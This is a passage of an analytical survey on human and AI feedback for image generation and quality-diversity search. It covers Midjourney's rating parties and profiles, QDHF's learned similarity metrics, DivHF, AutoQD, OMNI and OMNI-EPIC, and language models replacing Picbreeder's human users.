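The 2023 collections are still in use. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) tunes diffusion models on the first version of Pick-a-Pic and checks the results with the second version of HPS. Pick-a-Pic's visitors compared images from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and its contemporaries, and many of their choices presumably depended on flaws that newer generators rarely produce. Ma and colleagues say a main reason they built a new collection was the narrow range of quality in the older ones.

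### Midjourney's rating parties

Midjourney, which sells access to its own image generator, runs the best-documented commercial rating programme. Its help page *Complete Tasks* lists three uses for users' choices. Users pick favourites from a grid to build a personal profile, vote on which images should appear on the public Explore page, and compare pairs of images to calibrate a new version of the generator before its release.

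Midjourney held several rounds of pair ratings, which it calls rating parties, before version 8, whose first public test began on 17 March 2026 (*Midjourney V8 Prompting*, 2026). The first round, announced in *V8 Rating Party!*, used deliberately plain or bad images because labelling junk is part of the process. The second ran for one day and used prompts that ask for written text, to improve the lettering. The third shifted the focus from bad images to good ones. The final round paired images with strongly different styles, and Midjourney used the answers to calibrate personal profiles. It later asked for ratings at full 2K resolution too, and when it launched version 8.2 it thanked the raters for making the update possible. Its posts describe the rating tasks in detail but do not explain how the ratings change the model.

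Unlike Pick-a-Pic's visitors, these raters see images for random prompts by other users, and Midjourney asks which one they personally find more beautiful. Someone who didn't write the prompt can judge whether a picture is attractive but has only a rough idea of whether it is what the author wanted.

Midjourney gives each day's 2,000 most active raters an extra hour of fast computing time. It once suspended this reward because of automated clicking, and estimated the abuse at "perhaps as much as 50%". It later restored the reward, with bot detection and a threat to ban cheaters. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, who rated 5,445 pairs in about a week, found it easy to get into the daily top group and concluded that there were too few raters. One person's experience is weak evidence, but it suggests that a fairly small group of enthusiasts supplies much of the data, as on Picbreeder.

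### No parents and no archive

Once a strange picture was published on Picbreeder, users could keep branching from it. A rated image is added to the training data and slightly shifts the generator's weights, but the next image starts from noise rather than from the rated image. Pick-a-Pic stores every image it showed, including the losers, but as training examples, not starting points. Midjourney's Explore page is closer to Picbreeder's front page, although votes decide what appears there.

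An individual also has much less influence than on Picbreeder. Someone who makes 200 choices in a collection the size of HPDv3 supplies about 0.02% of it. On Picbreeder, 200 choices were enough for about ten ordinary sessions, and any of those sessions could start a new line of images.

Tuning also has a different target from MAP-Elites. MAP-Elites tries to raise the total score of the best artifacts of each kind, while tuning usually raises the average score of everything the generator draws. Gwern objects to using the average and wants a generator whose best image out of 100 beats all competitors. Suppose one generator always draws images that score 6, while another draws images that score 2, with a 5% chance each time of one that scores 9. The averages are 6 and 2.35, so tuning favours the first. But 100 images from the second will include at least one 9 more than 99% of the time. Gwern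 admits that this goal is harder to train for, and a person or a filter would still have to find the 9.

### What personal profiles restore

A prompt leaves most of a picture undecided. According to Midjourney's *Personalization (--p)*, the generator fills the gaps with the "combined biases and preferences" of its community. Profiles, which the company introduced in June 2024, fill them with one user's preferences. The Decoder's *Midjourney gets personalized models, v7 before summer, video by end of year* reports that David Holz, Midjourney's founder, describes a profile as a change in the model's bias rather than a style.

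In the three-design example, group 1 could get A and group 2 could get B, as with branching, whereas the shared model gave everyone C.

Midjourney's first profiles needed about 200 ratings. A later version started working at 40, was fairly stable by 200 and was still improving at 2,000. It also let users keep several profiles, so someone who likes both bare rooms and crowded baroque ones doesn't have to get an average of the two. A setting from 0 to 1,000 controls how strongly the profile affects the images. Engadget's *Midjourney launches its new V7 AI image model* reported that users had to rank at least 200 pairs of images before they could try version 7, the first to switch profiles on by default. Midjourney said this takes about five minutes, or a second and a half per pair, so profiles are based on first impressions.

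Two hundred picks between two images carry at most 200 bits, compared with about 78 for a 20-round session of picking one image from 15. But Gwern points out that a choice the model can predict with 95% confidence carries less than 0.29 bits. He complains that most of Midjourney's pairs were either this predictable or so dissimilar, such as a Dutch abstract painting and a swimsuit photograph, that a preference revealed nothing about the reason for it. Gwern noticed little improvement after about 400 ratings and thinks 50 well-chosen pairs could do better than 1,500 of Midjourney's. Midjourney has since replaced the pairs with scrolling grids for building profiles, which it says are faster and more accurate.

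Gwern still found the profile useful for countering the "Midjourney look" of bright colours and a single centred figure, often a woman. Another user in the same discussion said that after about 2,000 ratings, the profile had somehow captured their taste for narrative detail. Midjourney now relies heavily on profiles. In a post on the version 8 test, the company urged users to turn the setting up to 1,000 as soon as possible.

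Users can share a profile as a short code. Adding the code to a prompt applies the sharer's taste, but the code includes no pictures, so profiles don't bring back the archive. Moodboards, which steer the generator with a set of chosen images, are closer to branching because they start from particular images, but they don't record a lineage that others could follow.

Outsiders can't easily check how well a profile predicts its owner's choices. *Visual Personalization Turing Test* (2026) uses synthetic profiles, citing privacy as the reason researchers can't get real user data. Pick-a-Pic is an exception because it labels each choice with an anonymous user number. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses these numbers to fit a separate reward to each of 631 people, and holds back 50 of each person's choices for testing. This directly tests personal taste, but only for the roughly one-seventh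 of Pick-a-Pic users with the most recorded choices, whereas a Midjourney profile can start from 40 clicks.

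## Can a search learn what people count as different?

A quality diversity algorithm needs a definition of which artifacts count as different, and ratings don't provide one. Two photographs of a sofa may differ in colour, camera angle or whether a cat is on the sofa, and a program that counts the wrong differences fills its archive with pictures that look the same to people. Ding and colleagues' method, Quality Diversity through Human Feedback (QDHF), learns the diversity metric from similarity judgements during the search.

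Usually an expert chooses the metric instead. According to *Exploring Definitions of Quality and Diversity in Sonic Measurement Spaces* (2025), a study of searches for new sounds, this takes knowledge of the field and may miss important relationships. A program can also look for the main ways the artifacts found so far vary. The best-known method of this kind, AURORA, trains a network to compress each robot's sensor readings into a few numbers, then uses the distance between those numbers to measure how different two robots are. Ding and colleagues object that the ways current artifacts vary most may not be the ways that lead to new and better ones.

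### From three artifacts to a map

QDHF places every artifact on a map with few dimensions, usually two, and uses people's answers to decide how the map is laid out:

1. Describe. A fixed program turns each artifact into a list of features. For images this is CLIP, the network that matches pictures with captions, which gives 512 numbers.
2. Project. Each coordinate on the map is a weighted sum of the features. The weights start out arbitrary.
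3. Ask. A person sees three artifacts and says whether the second or the third is more like the first.
4. Train. The program adjusts the weights until distances on the map agree with the answers.
5. Search. MAP-Elites runs with the map as its grid. After a while the program draws new triplets from the archive, asks again, retrains the weights and sorts the archive into the new cells.

Suppose the person says that artifact 1 is more like artifact 2 than artifact 3. With $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$ for their positions on the map and $D$ for distance, training minimises the triplet loss:

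$$\mathcal{L} = \max\big(0,\; m + D(z_1,z_2) - D(z_1,z_3)\big)$$

The loss is zero only when artifact 3 is at least the margin $m$ farther from artifact 1 than artifact 2 is. If $m$ were zero, the program could get zero loss on every answer by placing all the artifacts at the same point.

Take a map with one dimension, where $z_1 = 0.2$, $z_2 = 0.5$, $z_3 = 0.3$ and $m = 0.1$. The map has artifact 3 closer to artifact 1, which contradicts the person, and the loss is

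$$\max(0,\; 0.1 + 0.3 - 0.1) = 0.3$$

Suppose training moves $z_2$ to 0.25 and $z_3$ to 0.6. The distances are now 0.05 and 0.4, and the loss is $\max(0,\, 0.1 + 0.05 - 0.4) = 0$. (In practice training changes the weights, so one answer shifts every other artifact on the map as well.)

This changes which artifacts compete. If each cell is 0.2 wide, artifacts 1 and 3 shared the cell from 0.2 to 0.4 before training, and the search would have discarded the worse one. After training, artifacts 1 and 2 share that cell and artifact 3 has its own. The same mechanism could prevent the failure in which novelty search endlessly rearranges silverware. If people keep judging two arrangements to be more like each other than like anything else, those arrangements end up in one cell, and the search gains nothing by making more of them.

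But if artifact 3 lost to artifact 1 before the person was asked, retraining doesn't bring it back, so the search has to find it again. The first metric is also the least reliable, because the program learns it from randomly generated artifacts, most of them poor. Ding and colleagues therefore train the metric four times, at the start and after 10%, 25% and 50% of the run, using a quarter of the judgements each time.

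The loss depends only on distances, so a rotated or mirrored map fits the answers equally well. Nobody names the axes in advance, but a person can sometimes name them afterwards. For the prompt "an image of a bear in a national park", the bears got smaller along one axis, and the landscape went from rocky to green along the other.

People may also disagree about similarity. If one person judges by colour and another by shape, they will give opposite answers about some triplets. The losses from two opposite answers add up to $2m$ if the other two artifacts' distances from the first differ by at most $m$, and to more otherwise, so training places both about equally far from the first. A map with two dimensions can use one axis for colour and the other for shape, but two dimensions are soon too few if many people each have their own idea of difference.

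### The robot arm and the maze

Ding and colleagues first tested QDHF on two problems where the true metric is known. In one, a flat robot arm with ten joints has to reach as many positions as possible while bending its joints as evenly as it can. The true metric is the position of the arm's tip. In the other, small neural networks steer a robot through a maze, and the true metric is where the robot ends up. Each map had 50 by 50 cells.

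A program answered every question in place of a person, by computing the artifacts' true positions and checking which of two artifacts was closer to a third. This makes it possible to measure how close the learned metric is to the true one, but it assumes a person who never makes mistakes and cares about exactly those two coordinates. Someone comparing three bent arms might well judge them by shape and ignore where the tip is.

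The results below are QD scores on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged over 20 runs for the arm and 10 for the maze. "All found" uses the true metric to sort every artifact the search produced. "Final archive" counts only the artifacts the method kept. For AURORA, the table gives the best of four variants in each column.

| Method | Arm, all found | Arm, final archive | Maze, all found | Maze, final archive |
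|---|---|---|---|---|
| AURORA | 53.0 | 18.3 | 40.0 | 22.9 |
| Metric learned once, at the start | 54.5 | 31.8 | 35.6 | 23.7 |
| QDHF | 72.5 | 56.4 | 42.0 | 22.5 |
| True metric | 74.8 | 74.8 | 42.7 | 42.7 |

On the arm, retraining clearly helped. Counting everything it found, QDHF closed nearly 90% of the gap between learning the metric once and knowing it from the start. Ding and colleagues emphasise this comparison, which shows that the learned metric led the search to the right places. But somebody who needs QDHF doesn't have the true metric, so they can't use it to sort 100,000 arm positions at the end. They get the final archive, which scored 56.4, about three quarters of what the true metric achieved. Its coverage was 59.9%, against 79.5% with the true metric. That 79.5% is probably close to the maximum, because the tip can reach only a disc, which fills about 79% of the square around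 it.

In the maze, QDHF beat the best version of AURORA by only 2 points when scored on all solutions found, with reported spreads of 1.7 and 2.1. The score of its final archive was no better than the others' and only a little over half the score reached using the true metric.

The features also made both problems easier than they look. With $\ell_i$ for the length of segment $i$ and $\theta_i$ for the angle of joint $i$, the horizontal position of the arm's tip is

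$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{10} \ell_i \cos(\theta_1 + \dots + \theta_i)$$

and the vertical position is the same sum with sines. Ding and colleagues gave QDHF exactly these ten cosines and ten sines as features, so a weighted sum of features can reproduce the true metric perfectly. In the maze, the features were the robot's coordinates at every step, including the last one, which is the true metric. AURORA received the same features, so the comparison between the two methods is fair. The experiments show that similarity judgements can pick out the right features from a list that already contains them. For pictures, nobody knows whether CLIP's 512 numbers contain what people go by.

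### How many answers it takes

The arm experiment used 1,000 judgements and the maze experiment used 200. When Ding and colleagues varied the number of judgements for the arm, more judgements led to a higher QD score. The score also closely followed how well the map predicted judgements held back from training. A user who doesn't know the true metric could therefore hold back some judgements and test whether the learned metric predicts them well enough to use.

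The maze may have gone worse because it had far fewer answers for each weight to be learned. Each answer carries at most one bit. The arm's map has 40 weights (20 features for each of two dimensions), so 1,000 answers supply at most 25 bits per weight. The maze's map has 1,000 weights (250 steps with two coordinates each, for each of two dimensions), so 200 answers supply at most 0.2 bits per weight. Positions along a path are closely related, so there is less to learn than 1,000 separate weights, but 200 answers may still have been too few.

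Ding and colleagues also flipped some of the arm's answers at random to imitate human error:

| Answers flipped | All found | Final archive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5 | 56.4 |
| 5% | 72.4 | 55.6 |
| 10% | 68.3 | 44.5 |
| 20% | 62.6 | 35.4 |

With 20% of the answers wrong, QDHF still did better than both AURORA and a metric learned once from perfect answers, but its final archive lost more than a third of its score. Runs also varied widely at the two higher error rates. Randomly flipped answers are a mild kind of error because they partly cancel out. If most people overlook the same difference, their mistakes all push the map in one direction.

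### Pictures, with DreamSim as the judge

The third experiment has no true metric. It uses latent space illumination, which runs a quality diversity algorithm on the inputs of a trained generative model. Earlier researchers used this to produce game levels, and later faces that match a description. Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity*, apply the idea to robots. They search the 50-number input of a model trained on many kinds of movement, and report good results on hard tasks where searches over a network's weights scored close to zero. They still give the algorithm a ready-made diversity metric, so searching a better space doesn't remove the need to define what counts as different.

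Ding and colleagues searched the starting noise of Stable Diffusion, which is 16,384 numbers for each picture. They measured quality by CLIP's score for how well a picture matches the prompt, and used a map of 20 by 20 cells. For comparison, they generated pictures from random noise and kept the 400 with the highest CLIP scores. They tested 100 single-subject prompts and 100 that combined two objects, such as "a brown car and a red clock".

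The judgements came from DreamSim, a model that predicts which of two pictures people would find more similar to a third. Its training dataset, NIGHTS, contains 20,019 triplets, according to *DiffSim* (2024), a later paper on measuring visual similarity. Each triplet has a reference picture, two altered versions of it, and people's answers about which version is closer to the reference. QDHF used 10,000 DreamSim judgements for its search, which would take a person about 14 hours at five seconds each. Once trained, DreamSim can supply judgements for any number of searches without more human work, but this also means that no person judged any picture while the search was running.

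| Single-subject prompts | Random noise, best by CLIP | QDHF |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | 67.64 | 68.47 |
| Average distance between pictures | 0.405 | 0.517 |
| Users who preferred the set | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| Users who found the set more varied | 24.8% | 66.7% |

The distance of 0.517 is weak evidence because DreamSim measured it, and QDHF had already spread its pictures out along the differences that DreamSim measures. The user study is a better test. For each prompt, 50 people on Mechanical Turk were paid one cent per comparison to judge two grids of 16 pictures without knowing which method had produced which. They judged QDHF's grid more varied two thirds of the time, so people could at least partly see the differences that DreamSim measures.

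The comparison still doesn't show what made the difference. The grid from random noise showed the pictures with the highest CLIP scores, which may resemble each other because they are all typical examples, while QDHF's grid sampled its map evenly. A stricter test would sort the random pictures into the same kind of map and sample it evenly too, to show how much the evolutionary search adds beyond the sorting.

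Ding and colleagues also tried a second baseline, choosing each new starting noise from 100 random candidates by taking the one furthest from the previous noise. The average distance rose only to 0.412, which they attribute to a strong bias in the diffusion model. A simpler explanation is that this baseline barely increases the distance between noises. Random vectors with 16,384 numbers are all nearly the same distance apart, so by my calculation the furthest of 100 is only about 1% further away than average. They also describe the random noise as uniform between 0 and 1, whereas Stable Diffusion was trained on bell-curve noise centred on 0. If they did use uniform noise, the baseline's pictures may be worse or less varied than the model's normal output.

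More variety also helped with prompts that combine two objects. Diffusion models often apply one object's attribute to the other, for example by making a car red when only the clock beside it should be. Users judged QDHF's set more accurate 52.8% of the time and the baseline's 40.6%. A more varied set is more likely to include an image that gets both objects right.

QDHF did less well on two prompts. For "an image of urban downtown", it produced day scenes and night scenes that otherwise looked much alike. Ding and colleagues think DreamSim doesn't generalise well to the ways cityscapes can differ. For the prompt about an astronaut riding a horse on Mars, most users found QDHF's pictures more varied, but more than half preferred the other set. Some said they wanted pictures focused on the subject.

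### A fuller question and a harder test

*Diversity from Human Feedback* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduced a similar method, DivHF, in a first version published eight days before QDHF appeared. As in QDHF, a person sees three artifacts, but in DivHF they pick both the most similar pair and the most different pair. These two choices rank all three pairs by similarity. There are six possible rankings, so each reply carries up to 2.6 bits of information, compared with one bit in QDHF.

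DivHF also trains with a different loss. It applies the Bradley-Terry formula, which preference models use for scores, to similarities:

$$P = \frac{e^{\lambda s_{12}}}{e^{\lambda s_{12}} + e^{\lambda s_{13}}}$$

$s_{12}$ is the similarity on the map of the most similar pair, $s_{13}$ is the similarity of the most different pair, and $\lambda$ sets how sharply the formula separates them. Training raises $P$. The triplet loss stops adjusting a triplet once it meets the margin, while this loss keeps adjusting it by smaller and smaller amounts.

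The test used four simulated walking robots. The true metric was the share of time that each foot spends on the ground, and a program again stood in for the person. The table gives each method's QD score as a percentage of the score with the true metric:

| Robot | No feedback | QDHF's loss | DivHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 29 | 31 | 33 |
| Walker2D | 30 | 53 | 50 |
| Ant | 3 | 33 | 35 |
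| Humanoid | 40 | 29 | 48 |

Feedback helped in most cases, but every learned metric here fell far short of the true one. The shortfall was much larger than QDHF's on the arm, even though DivHF used 25,000 questions and the arm experiment only 1,000. The features probably explain much of the difference. DivHF had to learn from a recording of the robot's whole movement that foot contact is what matters, without being given the relevant numbers. Wang and colleagues found that 10,000 questions could be too few, and they list the number of questions as a limitation. At five seconds each, 25,000 questions would take a person about 35 hours, and watching three robots walk probably takes longer than five seconds.

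The DivHF paper concludes that DivHF performs better than QDHF, but it tested only QDHF's loss, inside DivHF's own system, with all the questions asked before the search began. This setup omits QDHF's repeated retraining, which added 18 points on the arm task. QDHF's loss also did slightly better than DivHF's on Walker2D.

The DivHF results also cast doubt on judging a metric by how well it predicts held-back answers. On average, ranking the versions by prediction accuracy mostly agrees with ranking them by search score. But on HalfCheetah, the full version of DivHF ranked all three pairs in a triplet correctly 56% of the time and reached 33% of the true metric's score. A simpler version ranked them correctly only 35% of the time but reached 54%, so a metric can evidently misjudge many triplets and still guide the search usefully.

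### Finding differences without asking anyone

If the true metric can be found without people, these questions are unnecessary. *AutoQD* (Hedayatian and Nikolaidis, 2025) uses the mathematical fact that, under standard assumptions, a robot controller is completely identified by how often it gets into each situation and takes each action there. It estimates these frequencies from trial runs, giving later moments less weight, and compares controllers by how far apart their frequencies are.

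In principle, this comparison captures every difference, but it has far too many dimensions for a grid. AutoQD therefore keeps only the few directions along which the controllers found so far vary most, giving better controllers more weight, and recomputes those directions as the search continues. Like AURORA, the program still selects which differences matter by the amount of variation.

Hedayatian and Nikolaidis ran AutoQD on six simulated robots and scored it on a grid made from experts' metrics. AutoQD scored 1.2 to 3.4 times as high as a search that used those metrics from the start, although they ran each method only three times per robot. This seems to contradict Wang and colleagues, whose learned metrics mostly reached a third to a half of the true metric's score on similar robots. How much a search loses without the expert's metric must therefore depend heavily on the setup. The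 two studies used different search algorithms, which may explain part of the disagreement.

AutoQD also had the highest diversity on most of the robots by a second measure, but that measure compares controllers almost the same way AutoQD does. The measure has the same weakness as DreamSim's distances, and this time there was no user study.

The automatic choice went wrong on two robots. AutoQD gave too much weight to Walker2d's foot joints and missed ways of walking that lift the whole leg. On HalfCheetah, it found many ways of sliding slowly forward with subtle joint movements. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis call these novel and diverse, but a person watching three of them might say they all looked the same. AutoQD doesn't use human judgments of similarity, and the study didn't compare it with QDHF, which does.

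It also works only for things that act in an environment over time. A picture has no situations and actions to count, so for pictures the program needs another source of information about what people notice.

### When the metric measures the wrong thing

*Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues, 2026) trains a small group of models together and rewards each for behaving differently from the others, as measured by a metric chosen beforehand.

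In the submarine game *Seaquest*, the metric included how deep the submarine patrols, which turned out to affect the score. Models trained separately all stayed near the sea floor. The group spread out over different depths, and in four of five runs its best member patrolled just below the surface and outscored every separately trained model.

They then applied the method to language models solving mathematics problems, in groups of five. The metric measured how much Python code, mathematical notation and formatting a solution contained, and how often the model explicitly checked its work. A standard diversity measure, which estimates how many truly distinct members a group has, rose from 1.04 to 1.85 for one base model and from 1.03 to 2.57 for another. Accuracy fell by about one percentage point. A simple classifier was right more than 80% of the time when identifying which of the five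 had written a solution, compared with 20% for guessing.

But the group as a whole solved no more problems than five models trained separately. In one group, one member added Python code, another wrote in bulleted lists and two wrote plain prose. Hedayatian and colleagues acknowledge that the members differed mostly in presentation rather than strategy, and suggest learning the metric or deriving it from people's preferences.

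A language model can also write the metric. *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026) prompts a model to pick four moments in a robot's attempt to handle an object, such as the first contact with the gripper, and to write code that extracts information at those moments. This saves the expert's time, but the search will still vary only what the code measures.

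Similarity judgements wouldn't automatically fix the mathematics case either. A reader given three solutions and five seconds to pick the two most alike will probably also go by the formatting. To learn a metric for strategy, the program would have to ask someone who can follow the proofs which two solutions use the same idea.

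## Can AI models replace the human judges?

Some of the maze searches described earlier tested a million candidates in a single run. At one ten-second comparison per candidate, judging them all by hand would take one person about 2,800 hours, or sixteen months of full-time work. Ding and colleagues avoided this in their picture searches by using DreamSim, a model of people's similarity judgements, to make the comparisons.

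A person may be able to compare two pictures in ten seconds, but checking a proof takes much longer. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company posed about 4,000 problems, and that most results took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time. OpenAI says that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, advises treating this claim as unverified until others can run the model. If a specialist needed a week per manuscript, which is probably optimistic, one person would need about fourteen years to read them all.

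A computer can do some of the checking. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a version in Lean, a language in which a program verifies each step of a proof. Such checks matter, as OpenAI had to withdraw three manuscripts within a day over a sign error. But Lean can't check whether a theorem is new or worth knowing. OpenAI decided that itself. It posed the problems and, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, published the results it judged significant enough. An open-ended search would also have to choose its own problems, so it would need this kind of judgement far more often.

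In July 2025 OpenAI reported that a model had solved five of the six problems in that year's math Olympiad. A month earlier the mathematician Terence Tao had thought Olympiad problems were still too hard for AI to solve in real time. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* quotes him on the long proofs that people would have to mark during training: "You can't hire enough humans to grade those". The shortage of graders evidently held progress back less than he expected. But Olympiad markers largely agree on what a correct proof is, and nobody has a comparable standard for judging whether a theorem is interesting.

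### Which tasks are boring?

The argument for using a language model as the judge is that it has read an enormous amount of text in which people describe what they find interesting or dull. Zhang and colleagues used this in OMNI to choose training tasks for an agent, a program that learns by trial and reward. They call a language model in this role a model of interestingness. Training works like this:

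1. Test. The program regularly tests the agent and keeps two running averages of its success rate on each task, one that changes quickly and one that changes slowly.
2. Measure learning progress. This is the gap between the two averages, adjusted so that gains on tasks the agent rarely completes count for more. A falling success rate also counts, which sends the agent back to tasks it is forgetting.
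3. Ask. The language model reads which tasks the agent already does well and predicts which of the others people would find interesting.
4. Weight. Tasks with more learning progress come up more often, but the program multiplies the weight of every boring task by 0.001.

If $r_i$ is the rate at which task $i$ would come up on learning progress alone, its final probability is

$$P_i = \frac{m_i\,r_i}{\sum_j m_j\,r_j}, \qquad m_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the task is interesting} \\ 0.001 & \text{if it is boring} \end{cases}$$

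Suppose a pool has 15 interesting tasks and 90 boring ones, all with the same learning progress. Without the language model, the interesting tasks get 15/105, or 14%, of the training. With it, they get 15/15.09, or 99.4%.

Those are the task counts for the main test, which used Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft where the agent gathers materials and makes tools. Zhang and colleagues also added 1,023 tasks that the agent always fails. The table gives the median number of tasks learned over ten runs. A task counts as learned if the agent's success rate is at least 20%.

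| How the program chose tasks | All tasks learned (of 105 possible) | Interesting tasks learned (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly at random | 4 | 3 |
| Learning progress | 55 | 9 |
| Learning progress and language model | 82 | 14 |

With the language model, the agent spent much less time on boring tasks but learned more of them, roughly 68 compared with roughly 46 without the model. This makes sense if the boring tasks mostly repeat the interesting ones, since an agent that is good at collecting wood can also collect it five times.

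Zhang and colleagues decided which tasks were boring. In the main test, these were numerical repeats, such as collecting two to ten pieces of wood. One further test used combinations of interesting tasks, and another used synonyms, such as "gather wood" for "collect wood". The prompt gave GPT-3 examples of how to choose. When they replaced GPT-3 with an ideal judge, the agent did about equally well, which shows that GPT-3 could recognise the kinds of triviality they had in mind. They didn't ask other people which tasks were interesting, and in the main test a program that ignored the numbers in task names could have done the same job.

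A language model would be more useful where nobody can list every kind of trivial task. Zhang and colleagues tried this in a simulated kitchen with unlimited possible tasks, where GPT-4 proposed new ones from a list of what the agent could and couldn't do. The agent learned 13 tasks, compared with 2 when random tasks were selected by learning progress and none with uniform sampling. But the random tasks could have up to ten stages and were mostly too hard, while GPT-4 could suggest something easy, such as picking up the knife. Much of the gain may therefore have come from choosing tasks of the right difficulty.

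Under a proposal called open-endedness with human feedback, a language model isn't expected to replace people permanently. People evaluate its output as often as necessary to correct it.

### Writing the tasks as well as judging them

*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) has language models write the tasks themselves. One model reads a few similar tasks from the archive, including some the robot learned and some it failed, and describes a new one. Another writes the Python code for the simulated world and the reward. A model then compares the new task with the most similar ones in the archive and discards it if it isn't interestingly different. Otherwise, a simulated robot trains on the task, and further code checks whether the robot succeeded. When the robot fails, the code-writing model can change the task, for example by removing some obstacles.

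In one run the robot learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the interest check rejected only one. Perhaps the first model rarely proposed dull tasks, or perhaps the judging model was too lenient. Faldor and colleagues' comparison doesn't show which, because they removed the request for interesting tasks and the interest check together.

The search was less varied without the archive or without the judgement of interest. Faldor and colleagues measured variety by using each task's description and code to place it on a two-dimensional map, then counting how many grid cells the tasks filled. The full system filled more cells than either reduced version, with a reported p < 0.05 from three runs of each version. If the test compared one final value per run, an exact calculation can't give a p-value below 0.05, because even the most extreme of the 20 possible orderings would occur by chance one time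 in 20. The difference may be real, but the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests.

A more basic problem is that their measure of progress relies on much the same judgement that the full system used to select its tasks. It counts tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard, that the robot eventually solves, and that a language model rates as interesting compared with earlier ones. The full system should therefore score well even if people would disagree with those ratings. Faldor and colleagues did not test whether people found the tasks interesting. They asked 50 people only whether a robot had completed its task, and the automatic check agreed with them 72.7% of the time.

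### Judging texts and reasons

*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023), by Bradley, Dai and colleagues, applies MAP-Elites to creative writing. A language model varies the texts, scores their quality and decides which cell each belongs in. The researcher writes the questions the model uses to judge the texts in plain language, such as whether a story has a happy ending.

The program places a text on a scale using the probability the model gives each possible answer. Bradley and colleagues observed that equal steps on this scale don't correspond to equal changes in the text. In an invented example, the model gives a tragic ending a 5% probability of being happy, a bittersweet one 92% and a joyful one 99%. In a grid of ten equal cells, the bittersweet and joyful stories share the last cell, so the search discards one of them even though a reader could tell them apart. The researcher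 also has to name the dimensions beforehand, while QDHF learns them from people's similarity judgements.

The standard of quality can also belong to one person or company. Ishida, Makino and Sugiura (2026), in *QD-Rec*, search for recommendations that fit a written profile, such as that of a company looking for acquisitions. The candidates are fixed, but the reasons for choosing them are not. In each round:

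1. A statistical model selects a candidate, balancing its predicted score against how different it is from those already in the archive.
2. A language model writes a reason for choosing that candidate, using three earlier recommendations as examples.
3. A second language model reads the profile and compares the new recommendation with its three nearest neighbours. If it is new enough, it enters the archive.
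4. Otherwise the second model compares it with its nearest neighbour, without knowing which is the newcomer, and the better one stays.

Ishida and colleagues used models from different companies for writing and judging, because models may favour their own output. With Walt Disney as the buyer and 6,332 companies to choose from, the average score in the final archive was 2.91 out of 10. Versions that chose companies at random scored 2.51 and 2.40. The judging model gave these scores during the search, so the same model both steered the search and graded the result, and nobody at Disney rated the recommendations.

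One test did use human ratings. The candidates were children's books that a reader had already rated from 1 to 5 on Goodreads, and a summary of the reader's past reviews served as the profile. For one reader, the full method's books averaged 4.15 stars, compared with 4.15 and 4.17 for the two versions that chose books at random. For another, they averaged 4.12, compared with 4.17 and 4.19. The full method built larger archives, but learning from the reader's ratings didn't help it find books the reader liked more. There may have been little room for improvement, since readers usually choose books they expect to like. The ratings were for the books themselves, so they can't show whether the reasons given for them were convincing.

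A run of 1,000 evaluations cost about $13 to $62, or 1 to 6 cents each, including the writing. Lehman and Miikkulainen paid people 5 cents to rate nine images, and Ding and colleagues paid one cent per comparison. So a language model isn't clearly cheaper than crowd workers for simple visual judgements, although it is available at any hour and is far cheaper than someone qualified to assess an acquisition.

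### Models as Picbreeder's users

Picbreeder allows a more direct comparison, because its human users left a record of what they bred. Earle and colleagues replaced them with vision-language models, which take images and text as input. In each session, a model sees 100 images from the archive, branches from one or starts from scratch, picks parents for 20 generations, and publishes an image with a title. Other instances rate the images. Earle and colleagues fixed the session length because the models published too quickly when they could choose when to stop. The default model was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could see the current and previous batches. Each experiment ran for 2,000 sessions, with six repeats.

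To measure visual coverage, a program picks 100 images that are as far apart as possible on a map from a vision model. It then finds the smallest radius at which circles around those images cover the whole archive. A larger radius means more variety. Recognisability is how well images match common object names, as described earlier.

| Who picked | Visual coverage | Recognisability |
|---|---|---|
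| Picbreeder's human users | 0.681 | 0.089 |
| Default model | 0.614 | 0.087 |
| Default model, with a quarter of picks random | 0.638 | 0.088 |
| 1,000 prompted personalities | 0.665 | 0.088 |
| Random choice | 0.612 | 0.080 |

The default model produced images nearly as recognisable as people's, but with no more visual variety than random choice. The gap in variety was 0.002, well within the variation between runs. Many of its images were near-duplicates. An archive could hold dozens of slightly different foxes or fishbones, and models that saw ten earlier turns published many soda cans viewed from above. A newer model, Gemini 3 Pro, did worse and kept producing mushrooms. The models also kept branching from the same few images, even when Earle and colleagues made most of the later picks random. Human users branched from a wider range of images.

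Prompting the models for different tastes helped. A language model wrote 1,000 personality traits, such as a fondness for images that evoke campfire smoke or a tendency to act like a bored teenager, and each session used one. This closed about three quarters of the gap in visual coverage between random choice and people. Ten personalities weren't enough. A model given one of them, a taste for the red of terracotta clay, published a large set of almost identical red squares.

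With 1,000 personalities, between 10% and 20% of the archive consisted of dense, mostly grey patterns that people can't interpret. These images were almost absent from the other experiments. Earle and colleagues suspect that they work like adversarial images, which cause a model to detect something that people don't see. The patterns may also have inflated a second measure of variety, on which the 1,000 personalities scored 0.734 and people scored 0.730. For that measure, Gemini captioned every image and a program calculated how much the captions differed. A meaningless pattern can get an unusual caption and so count as a new idea.

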